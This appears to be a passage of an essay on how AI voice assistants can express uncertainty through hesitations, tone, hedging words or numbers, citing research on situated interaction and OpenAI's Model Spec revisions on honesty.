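A reliable signal informs people whatever causes it. A car's fuel light is useful because it comes on when the tank is low. Likewise, if an assistant hesitates before answers it is 50% confident in, but not before those it is 90% confident in, users can tell which ones to check, even if a single line of code produces every "um".

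This is a good reply about the answer, but it doesn't address what users believe about the assistant. Like the people who thought Tan and Nov's slow chatbot was "thinking", a user might take an "um" for careful thought and trust the answer more. The objection also still applies in full when the signal is unreliable, as when an assistant says "um" at a fixed rate to seem natural, regardless of its confidence in each answer.

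Some artificial hesitations are less of a pretence than others. The robot said "So…" before it had made its decision, and what it said next depended on what it detected during the pause. A pitch contour is also easier to defend than an "um", because a fall-rise doesn't suggest that the speaker is searching for something. People routinely choose contours to be polite or to make a point, and nobody considers this deceptive in itself.

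Ulmer and colleagues want language models to follow human habits in expressing uncertainty, because people already interpret conversational systems by those habits. But they explicitly don't want models to seem more human than they already do. A developer can satisfy both aims with a written "probably", but this is much harder with an "um", which makes the voice more lifelike as well as expressing doubt. Using hesitation as a warning would be easier to justify if the company had checked that hesitations tended to accompany wrong answers and had told users what they meant.

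### Putting the doubt into words

Explicit statements can convey things that no tone can. Suppose a model is 60% sure of Tuesday. The remaining 40% may all be on Thursday, or it may be spread evenly over four other days. The tone would be the same in both cases, because the confidence in Tuesday is the same. Entropy, a measure of how spread out the possibilities are, tells them apart:

H = −Σ p · log2(p)

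The entropy is 0.97 bits in the first case and 1.77 bits in the second. In the first case, the assistant can say "Tuesday or Thursday, more likely Tuesday", and a user who knows they are busy on Thursdays can infer that the answer is Tuesday.

*Natural Communication about Uncertainties in Situated Interaction* (Pejsa, Bohus, Saw, Horvitz and colleagues, 2014) describes an animated assistant outside an office that recorded the entropy and source of each of its uncertainties. In a demonstration, it asked two visitors whether one of them was John, heard "Yes" and couldn't tell who had spoken. It explained that they were standing too close together and asked which of them was John. They moved apart, which a doubtful "John?" would not have told them to do.

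The assistant had separate policies for speaking and listening. While it listened, it showed doubt with its face and posture, at most once for each problem. When it spoke, it asked the visitors for help if they could give it. If they couldn't, as when it was unsure whether the owner of the office was running late, it said "I think" and looked away. Pejsa and colleagues deliberately had it leave many doubts unexpressed, because it was unsure far more often than a person would be. A voice assistant would also need to leave some doubts unexpressed, since a user who asks about Tuesday doesn't need to hear that it is slightly unsure of a surname. The researchers did not vary pitch, and they had not yet tested the policies on users.

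Numbers are more exact than words or tones. In the worked example, a listener who heard and believed "90%" or "50%" would have an error of 0.170, the lowest possible. Ulmer and colleagues report that people tend to prefer giving uncertainty in words but receiving it in numbers. The preference for receiving numbers is understandable, since people use "possible" for anything from 17% to 89%. But "63%" suggests a precision that models' estimates rarely have, so "about 60%" would be more accurate. Some listeners also find percentages hard to use.

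People may dislike doubt expressed in words. Marsi and van Rooden describe an unpublished experiment by Krahmer and colleagues in which 75 people rated written answers from an invented medical system. One group saw hedges such as "I think", another saw a thermometer showing the system's confidence, and a third saw neither. People thought the hedged answers were worse worded, but a low thermometer reading had no such effect. They were much harsher, though, on a thermometer that contradicted the truth than on a hedge that did, and they could spot the contradictions because the questions were easy.

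Users can therefore notice errors in an assistant's confidence more easily when it is stated clearly. If an assistant says "I'm 90% sure" and is often wrong, users can complain about the figure, but if it only sounds sure, they may never work out what misled them. Tone is also lost in a transcript, so the safest design puts any important doubt into words and uses a tone that supports them, or at least doesn't contradict them. Tone alone suits small differences in confidence, where a hedge in every sentence would be tiresome and a misunderstanding would do little harm.

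### What OpenAI's guidelines cover

An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, dealt with voice and uncertainty separately. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a section on style gave default guidance on delivery, including in voice conversations, for clarity and usability. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" and using the preset voice as separate rules.

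In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This could reasonably extend to the voice, since a firm tone on a guess gives a false impression even if every word is accurate. But the principle doesn't specify how an answer with 60% confidence should sound.

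OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style guidance. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now depend more on users' preferences. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that some of the deleted material, such as the instruction to love humanity, was never a matter of style. Tone of voice is similarly hard to classify. Warmth and speed are mostly a matter of taste, but how sure the voice sounds affects what the user believes. If a user asks for a brisk, confident voice, the assistant can use one and still be honest about a guess, provided it puts the doubt into words. KIberblick notes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so even with a written rule on tone, the voices would still need to be tested for how they sound.
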